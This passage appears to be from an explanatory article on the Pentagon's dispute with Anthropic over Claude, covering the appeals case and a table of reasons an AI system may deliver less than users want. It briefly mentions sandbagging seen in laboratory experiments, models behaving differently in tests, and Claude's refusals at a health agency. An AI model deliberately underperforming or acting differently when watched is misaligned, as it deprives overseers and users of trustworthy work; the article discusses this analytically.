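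Thayer's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It does less to justify treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur, because the company had stated its limits openly and offered to help with the move to a competitor. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

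### The supplier and the model

The dispute shows how easily people can confuse a company's decisions with a model's own conduct. An AI system could do less than its user wants for several reasons.

| Cause | Who decides | Known example | Would a new supplier help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier, openly | Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance | Yes, if it accepts broader terms |
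| Restrictions built in by the supplier | The supplier | Claude's refusals at a health agency | Probably, if its restrictions are looser |
| Secret tampering with a new version | The supplier | None documented | Only if the new supplier is more trustworthy |
| Sandbagging | The model itself | Laboratory experiments | Not necessarily |

The refusals in the second row happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Built-in restrictions can also lower the quality of an answer without causing a refusal. According to Anthropic's list of changes to the system card, Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard that passes requests for work on developing advanced language models to an Opus model. A user who did not know about the safeguard might suspect Fable of sandbagging,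 even though Anthropic had chosen the limit.

The Pentagon's case was mostly about the first three rows. It did not depend on evidence that Claude had secretly done bad work, and Anthropic said that outside the contract talks its government customers had only praised the model's performance. But some of the judges' questions applied to the model as well as the company. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque, and Katsas pointed out that the military would need a very different model within three months.

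Lin criticised the Pentagon for not explaining why its tests would miss a hidden bias. One possible explanation is the Safety Report's finding that some models behave differently in tests, but that is no reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon escaped Anthropic's terms by moving to OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it still has to check whether its new models are working as well as they can.
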